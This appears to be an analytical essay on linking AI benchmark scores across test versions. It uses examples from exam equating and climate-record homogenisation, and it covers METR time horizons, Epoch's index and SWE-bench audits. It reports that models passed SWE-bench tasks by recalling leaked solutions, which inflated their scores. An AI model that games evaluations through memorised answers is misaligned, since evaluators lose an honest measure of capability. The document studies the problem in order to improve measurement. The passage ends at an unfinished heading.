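Exam boards have dealt with this problem for decades. They cannot set the same paper every year, because pupils would learn the questions, so some boards repeat only part of it. Suppose last year's pupils averaged 60% on the whole paper and 50% on the repeated questions, and this year's pupils average 60% and 55%. This year's pupils did better on identical questions, so they are probably the stronger group. Their average on the whole paper was the same as last year's, so the rest of their paper must have been harder. Testing specialists call this method common-item equating.

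Many testing programmes do the calculation with an item response model, which gives every test-taker an ability θ and every question a difficulty *b*. The common two-parameter version is

p = 1/[1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))],

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer and *a*, the discrimination, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. METR's curve for time horizons has the same form, with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty, except that METR fits the steepness for each model and not for each task.

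The formula contains only the difference between θ and *b*, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Each fit therefore has an arbitrary zero. Suppose an evaluator fits two versions of a benchmark separately, with *a* equal to 1, and sets the average difficulty to zero in each. Three tasks appear in both versions:

| Anchor task | Difficulty, old version | Difficulty, new version | Old minus new |
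|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The new version is harder overall, so the same three tasks look easier beside the others. Adding the average difference of 0.9 to every value from the new version puts both versions on the old scale. An old model with an ability of 0.9 solves 71% of tasks of average difficulty on the old version, while a new model with an ability of 0.6 solves 65% of those on the new version. On the old scale, the new model's ability is 1.5, so it would solve 82% of tasks of average difficulty on the old version.

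When the evaluator also estimates the discriminations, the two scales can differ in their unit as well as their zero. The link then needs both a slope and a shift, commonly chosen to make the anchor tasks' curves match as closely as possible.

The choice of anchor tasks can determine whether a new version of a model appears better or worse than the old one. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro ten times each on two successive versions each of a small Llama model and a small Qwen model. Both new versions scored higher overall, but Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen 3 did the reverse. Llama would therefore appear to have declined if only the physics questions were used as anchors, as would Qwen if only the law questions were used. Testing specialists therefore advise making the anchor a smaller version of the whole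 test, with the same mix of subjects.

### The reading scores of 1986

The questions also have to be presented to the test-taker in the same way. This became clear in 1986 at the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American pupils, when reading scores for nine-year-olds and 17-year-olds appeared to fall implausibly far in two years.

The 1986 assessment repeated questions from 1984 word for word but changed their order, the time pupils had for them, and the other subjects in the same booklet. In 1988 the organisers carried out what amounts to a parallel run, giving some randomly chosen pupils the 1984 booklets and procedures and others those of 1986. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, who studied the anomaly for the Educational Testing Service, traced much of the apparent decline to the changes in procedure. The official long-term series for 17-year-olds goes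 from 289 points in 1984 to 290 in 1988 and has no value for 1986.

That series had risen by only five points since 1971. Even minor changes in presentation could outweigh such a small trend. Beaton afterwards advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

AI capabilities have moved much faster than American reading scores, so evaluators can tolerate larger errors, but they also make larger changes to their tests. METR ran the unchanged tasks of version 1.1 in a new harness, in which GPT-4o and o3 had done worse on the old tasks. If METR had linked the versions through the unchanged tasks alone, it would have mistaken part of this harness effect for a difference in ability. It avoided this by running some of the same models on both versions.

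### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An item response model can treat a whole benchmark as a single question, as Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) explains that the underlying framework estimates each model's capability, and each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination, from an incomplete table of scores. Some of the scores come from other organisations.

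The table does not have to be complete, because benchmarks form chains. If early models took tests 1 and 2, and later models took tests 2 and 3, test 2 connects the two groups. A saturated benchmark can still provide this connection, since it separates older models even when every new one gets nearly everything right.

As with single questions, the data do not determine the scale's zero or unit. When Epoch AI launched the index in 2025, it fixed both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Every other model's score depends on where the fit places it relative to those two.

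Epoch AI has to refit the whole table when it adds data, so old values can change. Suppose the fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.0, GPT-5 at 2.0 and a newer model at 2.8 in its own units. The newer model's index is

130 + 20 × (2.8 − 1.0)/(2.0 − 1.0) = 166.

A hard benchmark is then added to the table, and the new fit gives 1.0, 2.2 and 2.9. The same model now has an index of about 162, though its ability has not changed. NOAA's corrected temperatures for 1930 can change overnight for a similar reason. Anyone who uses an index value in a forecast or a safety policy should therefore also record the date of the fit.

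A joint fit also offers a way to handle a break within a benchmark. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold for that test in February 2026. An evaluator could treat the results before and after such an upgrade as two separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and discrimination, much as Berkeley Earth cuts a station's record at a break. The models' results on other tests would then link the two versions, even if no model took both. This is more flexible than subtracting a constant, but it still assumes that one curve per version fits every model, and experiments with scaffolds show that this assumption can fail badly.

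### More benchmarks, and copies of benchmarks

Lin and Lin apply a closely related method to scores that developers published with their own models. Their table has 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, but only 5,371 scores, about a tenth of the possible number. The expected score on benchmark *i* is

f(θ) = Φ(*a*ᵢ(θ − *b*ᵢ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same S-shape as the logistic curve. They alternate between fitting these curves and estimating the models' abilities. After each round, they rescale the abilities to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone adds a group of very strong models, the older models' numbers fall. That is harmless in a ranking but would be confusing in a record over time, so pinning two named models is the better choice there.

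To test whether the extra benchmarks help, Lin and Lin withheld some benchmarks and tried to predict how models would rank on them. For models with at least three scores on a conventional suite of ten benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.804 with that suite alone and 0.839 with all the remaining benchmarks, a gain of 0.035 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.052). So the additional scores contain useful information, even though developers choose which ones to publish.

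The curves themselves did not clearly help. A simpler method that fits a straight line to each benchmark reached a rank correlation of 0.849 on the same models. But the curves' main advantage is that they stay between 0% and 100%, and rank correlations are a poor test of that. For an evaluator converting a score of 95%, staying within those limits matters more than ranks.

Benchmarks that closely resemble one another cause a further problem because each counts as independent evidence. Five stations in one valley would distort a regional average in the same way. When Lin and Lin added complete copies of existing benchmarks, models moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights, and 0.63 places with a rule that gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. The rule can do worse than equal weights when models report different benchmarks, but calculating the weights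 separately for each model fixed this in their tests. It made almost no difference to the predictions for withheld benchmarks.

More important for homogenisation, 38 of the 148 benchmarks had scores from conflicting test conditions. Lin and Lin left these out in one of their checks. If the conflicts are scattered, other benchmarks can partly average them out. But if one developer tests all its models with an unusually generous harness on every benchmark, its scores will be too high everywhere and the fit will overestimate its models' ability. More benchmark scores from the same developer will not correct this. Someone has to run at least a few of its models in another harness.

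### Human time as a link

METR's time horizons compare tasks by how long they take human experts, instead of using other benchmarks. Two tasks that each take an expert four hours count as equally difficult, even if they come from different versions of the test. In principle, evaluators can therefore extend the scale with tasks that no earlier model could have attempted.

*BRIDGE* (2026) uses AI results to estimate human completion times for benchmarks that nobody has timed. It fits a two-parameter item response model to results on several benchmarks, finds that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and uses that relationship to convert difficulty into time. The resulting horizons double about every six months.

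A straight line fits most of METR's tasks fairly well, but not those between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch. In that range, AI results cannot distinguish a task that takes a person 2 minutes from one that takes 30, so an estimate of human time based on them could be wrong by a factor of 15.

METR needed longer tasks because the strongest models had become too capable for version 1.1. Since May 2026, METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks with much longer estimated human times and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models designed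 new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues also include appendices on estimating task difficulty, diagnostics for the time horizon, and a modelling method called MCI.

Because of the open-ended tasks, old and new results may no longer measure the same thing. A model could have a horizon of many hours on programming tasks with automatic checks but a much shorter one on tasks that need judgement. Putting both kinds on one scale of human hours would give an average that depends on the test's mix of tasks. Zhu and colleagues' condition that two scores must share an evaluation target would then require separate records for the two kinds of task.

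Human times for very long tasks are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much this uncertainty matters in METR's data. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, which leaves out those who would have needed longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

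An error that multiplies all human times by the same number also multiplies all horizons by that number, so the doubling time does not change. An error that differs between two joined sets of tasks can distort the trend. If the times are right for the old tasks but 30% too long for the new ones, models whose horizons depend mainly on the new tasks will have horizons that are 30% too long. At a doubling time of 131 days, that equals about 50 days of progress that did not happen. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, the times for long tasks would be too short and recent progress would be faster than it looks, but testing this requires data that METR has not published.

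A common scale is also not enough to determine where the trend is going. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits METR's results with a two-parameter item response model and several assumed growth curves, one of which levels off, but the data do not show which curve is right.

### When the anchor tasks leak

An anchor task stops working when its solution gets into the models' training data. In the example with three anchors, suppose someone posts the solution to task 3 online and the task's difficulty on the new version drops from 0.1 to −0.9. The difference for that task grows from 1.0 to 2.0, and the average of the three differences rises from 0.9 to 1.23. Every model on the new version then appears 0.33 units more able than it is. The new model in the example would have an estimated 86% success rate on old tasks of average difficulty, instead of 82%.

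Here the evaluator can see that task 3 disagrees with the others and drop it. The median difference is still 0.9. But if the solutions to all three tasks leak, all three differences grow and no task stands out, just as a pairwise comparison of stations misses a change that affects the whole network at once. Exam boards watch for single questions that become easier over the years, which they call item drift, and replace them, but on a public benchmark the drift can affect every task.

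SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from open-source software, shows how much of a shared task a model can memorise. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question three other models about the tasks over up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce original solutions or details of the task text. Gemini 3 Flash gave the text of a fix, including its line numbers, from only the task's identification number.

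OpenAI had also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the task description, and others checked for features that the description did not mention. If a model could not pass any of these 82 tasks by writing correct code, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, only 2.7 percentage points lower.

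The faults and the leaks make each other worse. A model that remembers the original fix knows the required function name, so it can pass a test that an equally good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning referred to a parameter that the task had not mentioned and that was introduced in a later release of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the improvement in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the 31 passes may not have come from memory, because a strong model can sometimes guess what a test requires. OpenAI does not estimate in its audit how many points contamination adds.

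No offset can repair such a record. Evaluators usually measure an offset by running one model on the old and new tests, but here the test stayed the same and the models changed. Rerunning an old model gives the same score as before, and running a new model on a frozen copy of the test gives the inflated score. To measure the effect directly, an evaluator would need a copy of the new model trained without the leaked material, which rarely exists. The effect also differs between models and grows with each training run, so it has no single size or date. SWE-bench Verified also lacks a clean early period to use as a reference, because its tasks come from public code that developers could have trained on before the benchmark existed.

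New tasks do not solve the problem for long. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and leading models' pass rates on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks are faulty and withdrew the recommendation. Its automated review, in which a researcher made the final judgement, found 200 faulty tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%).

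Some of these faults raise scores and others lower them. Tests that are too weak let incomplete work pass, and the automated review found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks. Another 23.3% had faults that should mostly block correct work. If those tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above 76.7%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed at least 26 of them, whether by luck, good guesses or memory. If an evaluator tried to link SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro through models that took both, the fitted line would reflect the faults in both benchmarks.

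Other benchmarks can help reveal a leak if most of them are clean. If a model does far better on one public test than its other results predict, that test may have leaked. But if most of the tests have leaked, their scores rise together, and the rise looks like capability in a joint fit. A single clean benchmark would then look faulty because its scores had risen more slowly.

### Looking for changes that nobody announced

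The same kind of comparison could in principle expose an undocumented change of harness. After fitting a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks, an evaluator can subtract the predicted scores from the actual ones and arrange the differences by test date. Suppose the differences on one benchmark have a standard deviation of 4 points, and that eight AI models were tested on it before a certain month and eight after. The gap between the two groups' average differences then has a standard error of 4 × √(2/8), or 2 points, so a break of 5 or 6 points would probably be visible.

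The cause would be unclear. Developers might have started training for that skill in the same month, or the tasks might have leaked. Climatologists comparing neighbouring stations seldom face this doubt, because the weather does not change at one station for years without also changing at its neighbours. For AI records, the comparison is therefore more useful for choosing which old model to run again than for calculating a correction. If the old model's score on the current harness differs from its earlier score by as much as the comparison suggested, the harness is the cause.

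A hosted model, which users reach through a company's servers, can also change while its name stays the same. Cacioli cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. OpenAI had labelled those two versions with different dates, so evaluators could tell them apart. Without such labels, evaluators can detect a change only from the model's answers.

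Average scores are a weak form of that evidence. The average rose by only 1.6 points between the two Llama versions that Cacioli tested, but 11.0% of the questions became reliably easier for the model and 10.3% reliably harder. Keeping the result for each question would reveal much more, provided the evaluator asks every question several times. A single run at temperature 0 missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it showed were not reliable. These counts also need some caution, because the number of questions on which Qwen got worse was no larger than when Cacioli randomly shuffled the version labels.

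To detect an unannounced change, an evaluator would have to ask the hosted model the same questions at regular intervals. The questions should be private and moderately difficult. Cacioli had to set aside 52% of the questions for Llama and 67% for Qwen because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. The evaluator would also need a reference series. An open model on the evaluator's own computer would be excellent for this because its weights cannot change. If both models' scores shift in the same week, the cause is probably the harness. If only the hosted model's score shifts, the cause is on the company's side, though the company could have changed a server setting rather than the model.

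The climatologists' test for a single shift gives an idea of how long this takes. Suppose each weekly score has a random error of 1 point, so that the difference between the two models scatters by about 1.4 points. After 16 weeks with a fall of 3 points in the middle, the test statistic is roughly

16 × 3²/(4 × 1.4² + 3²) = 8.5,

which is above the threshold of about 7 for a series of that length. A fall of 1 point gives only 1.8, and the test would miss it.

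Public records of AI evaluations rarely contain such a series. Most models appear on a leaderboard once, shortly after release, and nobody tests them again. An evaluator who starts weekly runs today can detect later changes, but can detect last year's changes only if someone saved the model's answers at the time.

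## Do corrections recover the truth? Planted errors and reference networks

Correcting a station's record usually makes it agree better with its neighbours. That is weak evidence that the correction is right, because the program calculates the correction to produce that agreement. Climatologists get stronger evidence by planting known errors in artificial records to see how much of the error a program removes, and by comparing corrected stations with a separate network that should need no correction.

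### Artificial records with secret breaks

*Benchmarking homogenization algorithms for monthly data* (Venema, Mestre and colleagues, 2012) describes a blind test by HOME, a European research project. Victor Venema alone made the artificial records, and only he knew where the errors were. Anyone could download the records and try to correct them. He released the answers only after the deadline, by which time participants had submitted 25 sets of corrections made with 13 methods.

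*Description of the COST-HOME monthly benchmark dataset and the submitted homogenized contributions* (Venema, Mestre and colleagues, 2011) explains how the artificial records were made to behave like real weather. The process started with corrected records from Austria, France and the Catalonian region. A program then reshaped random numbers until they matched those records in their spread of values, mix of fast and slow variations, and correlations between stations. This gave 15 usable networks for temperature and 15 for rainfall, each with 5, 9 or 15 stations and 100 years of data.

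Venema then added errors, giving each station about five breaks per century, with a typical size of 0.8 °C or 15% of the rainfall. In 30% of the networks, 30% of the stations also had a break at the same time. Readings at one temperature station in ten drifted for 30 to 60 years, as they might beside a growing town or tree. Each network had its own random climate trend, so participants could not use their knowledge of global warming to guess the answer.

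The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the 100-year trend, in °C per century for temperature and millimetres per century for rainfall. PRODIGE estimates all the breaks together. MASH, from the Hungarian weather service, compares each station with several reference series. The regional figures are for the average of all stations in a network.

| Method | Temperature, station | Temperature, region | Rainfall, station | Rainfall, region |
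|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.19 | 0.53 | 15.0 | 7.4 |
| PRODIGE | 0.33 | 0.26 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| MASH | 0.35 | 0.33 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| NOAA's pairwise program | 0.69 | 0.48 | not entered | not entered |
| A method without neighbours | 2.52 | 1.15 | 27.8 | 17.4 |

PRODIGE and MASH removed about 70% of the error in station temperature trends, and NOAA's program removed about 40%. Regional trends were harder to improve. Breaks at different stations partly cancel in a regional average, so there was less error to remove, and much of what remained probably came from the simultaneous breaks. The remaining errors had no consistent direction across the networks, as expected, since the planted breaks had none.

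The method that didn't use neighbouring stations more than doubled the error. It relied on each station's own record, where a real change in the climate looks like a break. Only one participant tried this, and the strong random trends may have made the task unusually hard.

Finding many breaks did not guarantee an accurate trend. PRODIGE and NOAA's program both found about a third of the breaks, and NOAA's program raised fewer false alarms, yet PRODIGE removed far more of the trend error. NOAA's program may have done worse because the networks were small, since it normally uses up to 40 neighbours. Another program, Climatol, was good at finding breaks but had a fault that flattened nearly every temperature trend, and a test that counted only correct detections would not have revealed it.

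After the deadline, the developer of ACMANT submitted a new version that cut the station trend error from 0.63 °C per century in his blind entry to 0.23 °C. He had used the released answers to improve it, so Venema and colleagues warn that it might not do as well on real data. AI developers who tune a model on a public benchmark create the same doubt about its score.

### Why rainfall was harder

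Most methods improved the rainfall trends of individual stations, but only three entries improved the regional trends, two of them by less than 5%. PRODIGE increased the regional error by about a third.

Rain varies more from place to place than temperature does. In the artificial data, the best-matched pairs of stations had a correlation of 0.90 for temperature and 0.81 for rainfall. By the earlier formula for the difference between two series, the noise left after subtracting a neighbour has about 20% of one station's variance at the first correlation and 38% at the second. (Rainfall methods use ratios instead of differences, so this is only a rough guide.)

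Venema and colleagues argue that low correlations should only reduce the improvement, not make the data worse. The methods found rainfall breaks better than chance, so they suspect that the sizes of the corrections were poorly estimated. PRODIGE's entries support this. The monthly rainfall values started with a typical error of 10.6 mm. One correction factor for the whole year reduced it to 9.0 mm, but a separate factor for each month raised it to 12.8 mm. Each monthly factor is estimated from a twelfth of the data, so its random error is about √12, or 3.5, times as large. Venema and colleagues therefore recommend annual factors for typical rainfall networks, even though real offsets can vary with the season.

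The participants also had less experience with rainfall, and less is known about what its breaks look like. In the temperature test, the planted breaks shifted neighbouring stations in the same direction less often than real breaks tend to, so real regional averages have larger errors than those in the test, which matters most for a national trend.

### A hundred versions of the same program

Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012), in *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures*, tested NOAA's program on errors that were mostly in one direction. They built eight artificial versions of the U.S. network from climate model output, using the locations and record lengths of about 7,200 real stations. Peter Thorne planted the errors. Claude Williams and Matthew Menne, who had developed the program, learned what the errors were only after running it.

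The standard program was run alongside 100 versions with 17 settings chosen at random, including the number of neighbouring stations, the threshold for detecting a break, and whether to use station histories. Comparing the results shows how much they depend on the developers' judgement.

One artificial record had no errors, and no version of the program moved its national trend away from the true value. In another, the planted breaks were large but had no overall bias towards warming or cooling, and the corrected trends clustered around the true value. Four more records combined the same errors with different climates. Many of these errors made the country appear to warm faster than it did, including a change in the 1980s at 70% of stations. Every version of the program moved the trend in all four records towards the true value, and in one of them the standard version and some others removed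 more than 95% of the error.

The hardest record had about ten breaks per station. Most were small, many shifted the readings in the same direction, and 40% were missing from the station histories. The program removed only part of the error in this record. In the tests with one-sided errors, it rarely overcorrected, and then only slightly, so nearly all the remaining error was in the same direction as the original error.

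Williams and colleagues give two reasons. Breaks that the program misses tend to go in the same direction as those it finds, so they leave a bias. The missed breaks also make the other corrections too small. Suppose a new sensor lowers one station's readings by 0.4 °C, while a similar change lowers its neighbour's by 0.1 °C, too little for the program to detect. The difference between the stations then changes by only 0.3 °C, so the program corrects the first station by that amount.

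In the real U.S. network, all 101 versions raised the trend in maximum temperatures. From 1979 to 2010, raw maxima warmed by 0.11 °C per decade and corrected maxima by 0.15 to 0.30 °C. Williams and colleagues conclude that NOAA's standard corrections probably still understate this warming. The trend in minimum temperatures since 1900 is less certain, because some versions raised it and others lowered it.

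These results depend on how closely the artificial errors resemble real ones. All the planted errors were sudden steps of the same size in every season, so the tests do not show how well the program handles slow urban warming or a sensor whose offset is larger in winter.

### A network that should need no correction

NOAA began building the U.S. Climate Reference Network in 2001, partly in response to criticism of its older stations. It has 114 stations in the contiguous United States, all at open rural sites. Each station has three calibrated thermometers in fan-ventilated shields, takes readings every two seconds and sends them by satellite. NOAA staff maintain the stations and monitor the readings, so they can see when one thermometer drifts away from the other two.

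Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the impact of U.S. Historical Climatology Network homogenization*, used the reference network to check the corrections from January 2004 to August 2015. They first reran NOAA's program without the reference stations. Otherwise the program could have used those stations as neighbours when making its corrections, which would have produced part of the agreement between the corrected records and the reference stations.

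Over those years, the breaks in the older network had little net effect on the country's trend, so the raw and corrected national averages were too similar to show whether the corrections worked. Hausfather and colleagues therefore compared individual stations, using 651 pairs of an old station and a reference station within 100 miles (161 km) of each other. The corrections brought the old stations' trends much closer to those of their paired reference stations and significantly reduced the differences between the pairs' monthly temperatures (p < 0.01). After correction, trends varied about as much among the old stations as among the reference stations. The results were similar for the 191 pairs within 50 miles and the 1,393 within 150 miles.

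Such a short record is a sensitive test for single breaks because, by the earlier formula, a drop of 0.4 °C halfway through ten years lowers the trend by 0.6 °C per decade. But the 651 pairs are not independent evidence. They share only 75 reference stations, each of which appears in almost nine pairs on average.

One remaining discrepancy was that maximum temperatures rose more slowly at the old stations than at the reference stations. Correction closed only a little of the gap. Because the gap grew fairly steadily and was widespread, Hausfather and colleagues suspect the instruments, which at most old stations are electronic sensors without fans.

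The overlap began largely after the two changes that most affected the national record, the move to morning readings and the switch to electronic sensors, so the comparison cannot directly test the corrections that raised the national trend. It does show that the program repairs isolated breaks at individual stations. Hausfather and colleagues argue that this success at least suggests the program worked in earlier decades too, because the same program handles both periods, but they add that the kinds of break may have changed. The blind tests with one-sided errors are better evidence for the earlier decades.

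### The dispute over adjusted temperatures

Corrected U.S. temperature records show roughly twice the warming rate of the raw data over the past century, as Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the impact of Historical Climate Network homogenization*, a summary for general readers. Some critics therefore suspect that the warming comes from the corrections. Steirou and Koutsoyiannis (2012), in *Investigation of methods for hydroclimatic data homogenization*, objected that the methods were mainly statistical, had little support from experiments, and rarely used station histories.

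*Evaluation of the Homogenization Adjustments Applied to European Temperature Records* (O'Neill and colleagues, 2022) provides much more detailed evidence against the corrections. Over ten years, Peter O'Neill saved the global data from 3,689 of NOAA's almost daily runs. He and his colleagues then collected the histories of more than 800 European stations. In the current version of the data set, only 16% of the breaks appeared in more than three-quarters of the runs, and 64% appeared in fewer than a quarter. Only 19% of the breaks came within a year of a documented change.

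At Cheb in the Czech Republic, the program found breaks on 18 different dates over 1,770 runs. Two appeared in every run, including one in the month of a documented instrument change in 1955, and seven appeared in fewer than 5% of runs. Depending on the day, a researcher could have downloaded any of 269 different sets of corrections for Cheb. At Valentia Observatory in Ireland, the program missed a 2001 station move in the five versions that some of the same researchers had checked earlier, although parallel readings had shown that the move caused a false cooling of 0.3 °C.

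These percentages make a typical version of the data look less stable than it is, because a break found in one run counts as much as one found in every run. If breaks in each frequency band appear about as often as the middle of the band, about half of the breaks in any one day's version appear in more than three-quarters of runs, and only about a fifth appear in fewer than a quarter. A break also counts more than once if its estimated date moves by a few months. At Cheb, for example, 77% of runs found a similar break on one of three dates in 2012 and 2013.

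The lack of matches with station histories is also ambiguous, since many real changes went unrecorded. But it leaves users with no independent reason to trust a break that is detected only some of the time. Anyone studying a single town has good reason to worry about this instability. O'Neill and colleagues did not examine how it affects long-term trends. Williams and colleagues' experiment suggests that the effect on a national average is smaller, since the program's corrections moved the trend in the right direction even when its settings were changed substantially.

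O'Neill and colleagues also repeat a criticism about an effect they call "blending". If most of a rural station's neighbours are in growing towns, correcting the station to match them may add urban warming to its record. This could happen, and neither blind test examined it closely. Only a tenth of Venema's temperature stations had slow drifts, and the artificial U.S. records had none. The comparison with the reference network offers some evidence against a large recent effect. If blending had added much warming, the corrected stations should have warmed faster than the rural reference stations, but the corrected stations' maxima warmed more slowly.

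The blind tests count against the broader charge that the program itself creates warming. The program left the trend in the error-free record alone, and it reduced the warming trend when planted errors had made it too large. It also reduced warming in real data. After correction for observing time, U.S. minimum temperatures rose by 0.31 °C per decade from 1979 to 2010, and all versions of the program lowered that figure, to between 0.20 °C and 0.29 °C. According to Skeptical Science, both neighbouring stations and reanalyses support the size of NOAA's global corrections.

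Corrections also affect the estimate of global warming much less than the U.S. figures suggest. Chan and colleagues' corrections add 0.16 °C per century over land, which covers about 29% of the Earth, so they add roughly 0.05 °C per century to the global average. Ocean corrections reduce the estimated warming because they raise early sea temperatures to account for water cooling in buckets. Together, land and ocean corrections lower the estimate of global warming over the past century, as Hausfather's 2015 figures showed. Skeptical Science's *Homogenization of Temperature Data* also describes the effect of weather station changes on global estimates as modest.

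Lundstad and colleagues recently extended these checks to much older data, comparing early records corrected by three programs with a reconstruction of past weather that goes back to 1836. One program, Bart, found substantially more breaks than the others, but the records corrected by all three agreed well with the reconstruction. Agreement was better in France, which has many stations, than in Southeast Asia, which has few. The study measured agreement partly by correlation, which depends heavily on short-term variations, so a record can score well and still have the wrong long-term trend.

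### Hiding a score and predicting it

AI evaluators can test a correction without inventing any data. When several models have scores on both versions of a test, an evaluator can hide one model's new score, use the other models to fit the link between old and new scores, and compare the predicted score with the hidden one. Benton and Carroll tested their exam methods in a similar way, but with at least 50 candidates per test, many more than the number of models in most AI comparisons.

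METR's seven published pairs of time horizons are enough for a small test. The table shows the typical error in predicting each model's new horizon from its old one, using a link fitted to the other models in that column. An error of 50% means the prediction is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The last column leaves out the two GPT-4 models.

| Conversion | All seven models | Five newer models |
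|---|---|---|
| Keep the old horizon | 52% | 28% |
| Change by a constant percentage | 63% | 18% |
| Fit a straight line to the logarithms | 42% | 38% |

Across all seven models, the line does best, and the constant percentage correction does worse than no correction. Across only the five newer models, the constant percentage correction does best, and the line does worse than no correction. Most of the line's error comes from Claude Opus 4.5. A line through the other four models predicts a horizon of about 590 minutes for it, but METR measured 320.

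With so few models, one unusual result can change the order, and the measured horizons are uncertain. But the line fails for much the same reason as the monthly rainfall factors did, since fitting it means estimating an extra quantity from too little data. Extrapolation then magnifies the error. Before using a link, evaluators should check that it predicts hidden scores better than no correction does.

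### Planting a harness change

A blind test like Venema's would also be possible for AI records, though the design proposed here is not an established method. One team would take the stored answers of about twenty models that all ran on the same harness, and secretly change how some of them are scored. It could reject one correct answer in eleven at random, to imitate a faulty parser, or fail every answer above a certain length, to imitate a tighter output limit. It should leave some records unchanged. A second team would get the altered scores, an incomplete changelog and a few anchor models, and try to recover the original record.

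Using stored answers makes the test more realistic than drawing results from a formula. For example, a length limit would lower long-winded models' scores most, without anyone having to decide by how much. The imitation is imperfect, because a model told about the limit might write shorter answers. Venema and colleagues found that data with simple random noise were easier to correct, with trend errors about 15% smaller than on the realistic data. An item response model would have a similar advantage if the test results came from the same curve it fits.

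Item response models also need many test-takers. Suppose ten models take the old version of a test and ten others take the new one, with 20 anchor tasks in both. If each task has an even chance of success and the models' abilities are already known, the standard error of the link is

√[8/(10 × 20)] = 0.2

on the logit scale, or about five percentage points near a score of 50%. With 100 models on each version, it would be about 1.6 points. These are the best cases, because a real fit must estimate the abilities too. A simulation with known abilities and difficulties would show how much larger the error becomes with unusual models or tasks that differ in discrimination.

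Planted changes could also reveal the undercorrection that Williams and colleagues found. Suppose a benchmark goes through ten revisions, and each lowers scores by two points on average. Three anchor models take both versions each time. If the offset varies between models with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each score has a random error of 1.5 points, the standard error of each estimated offset is

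√[(2² + 2 × 1.5²)/3] = 1.7 points.

An evaluator who corrects only when the estimate is more than twice its standard error would correct about one revision in five. Those corrections would be too large, averaging 4.3 points, but would remove only about 9 of the 20 points lost over ten revisions. Subtracting every estimate would remove all 20 on average, with a standard error of about 5 points. Ignoring a small, uncertain offset can be sensible when comparing two scores, but it works poorly for a long record if most revisions shift scores in the same direction.

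### A reference evaluation for AI

Another proposal is to build an AI counterpart of the Climate Reference Network, a small set of private tasks with a fixed harness, stored copies of all the software it needs, generous time limits and several runs per model. Evaluators would run every important model on it alongside the public benchmarks. If a correction to a public benchmark is right, the corrected gaps between old and new models should match the gaps on the reference set more closely than the uncorrected gaps do. Evaluators should fit the correction without using the reference results, as in Hausfather and colleagues' study.

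Such a test would become outdated much faster than a weather station. At METR's estimated rate, time horizons grow 6.9-fold a year, or about 330-fold in three years. If the best models can do 16-hour tasks today, a reference set that could still challenge the best models in three years would need tasks of about 5,300 hours, more than two and a half years of full-time human work. Nobody could build and check many tasks that long. The tasks could also leak, because an evaluator who tests a hosted model has to send them to the company's servers.

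Evaluators would therefore need to replace the reference set often, perhaps every year, and run each new set alongside the old one before retiring the old one. They could also keep a group of open models with fixed weights and run all of them whenever a benchmark changes. But as newer models surpass the group, it becomes a poorer guide to how a change affects the strongest models, so evaluators would have to keep adding strong open models to it.

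## Safety scores and changes of judge

A program can check an agent's software repairs but usually can't tell whether a reply to a dangerous request was safe, so developers use another AI model to grade most safety tests. This judge is often the part of the measuring tool most likely to change, because AI companies keep replacing and withdrawing their models. The judge's instructions also change when a developer revises its rules on what a model may say.

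### How a safety score is made

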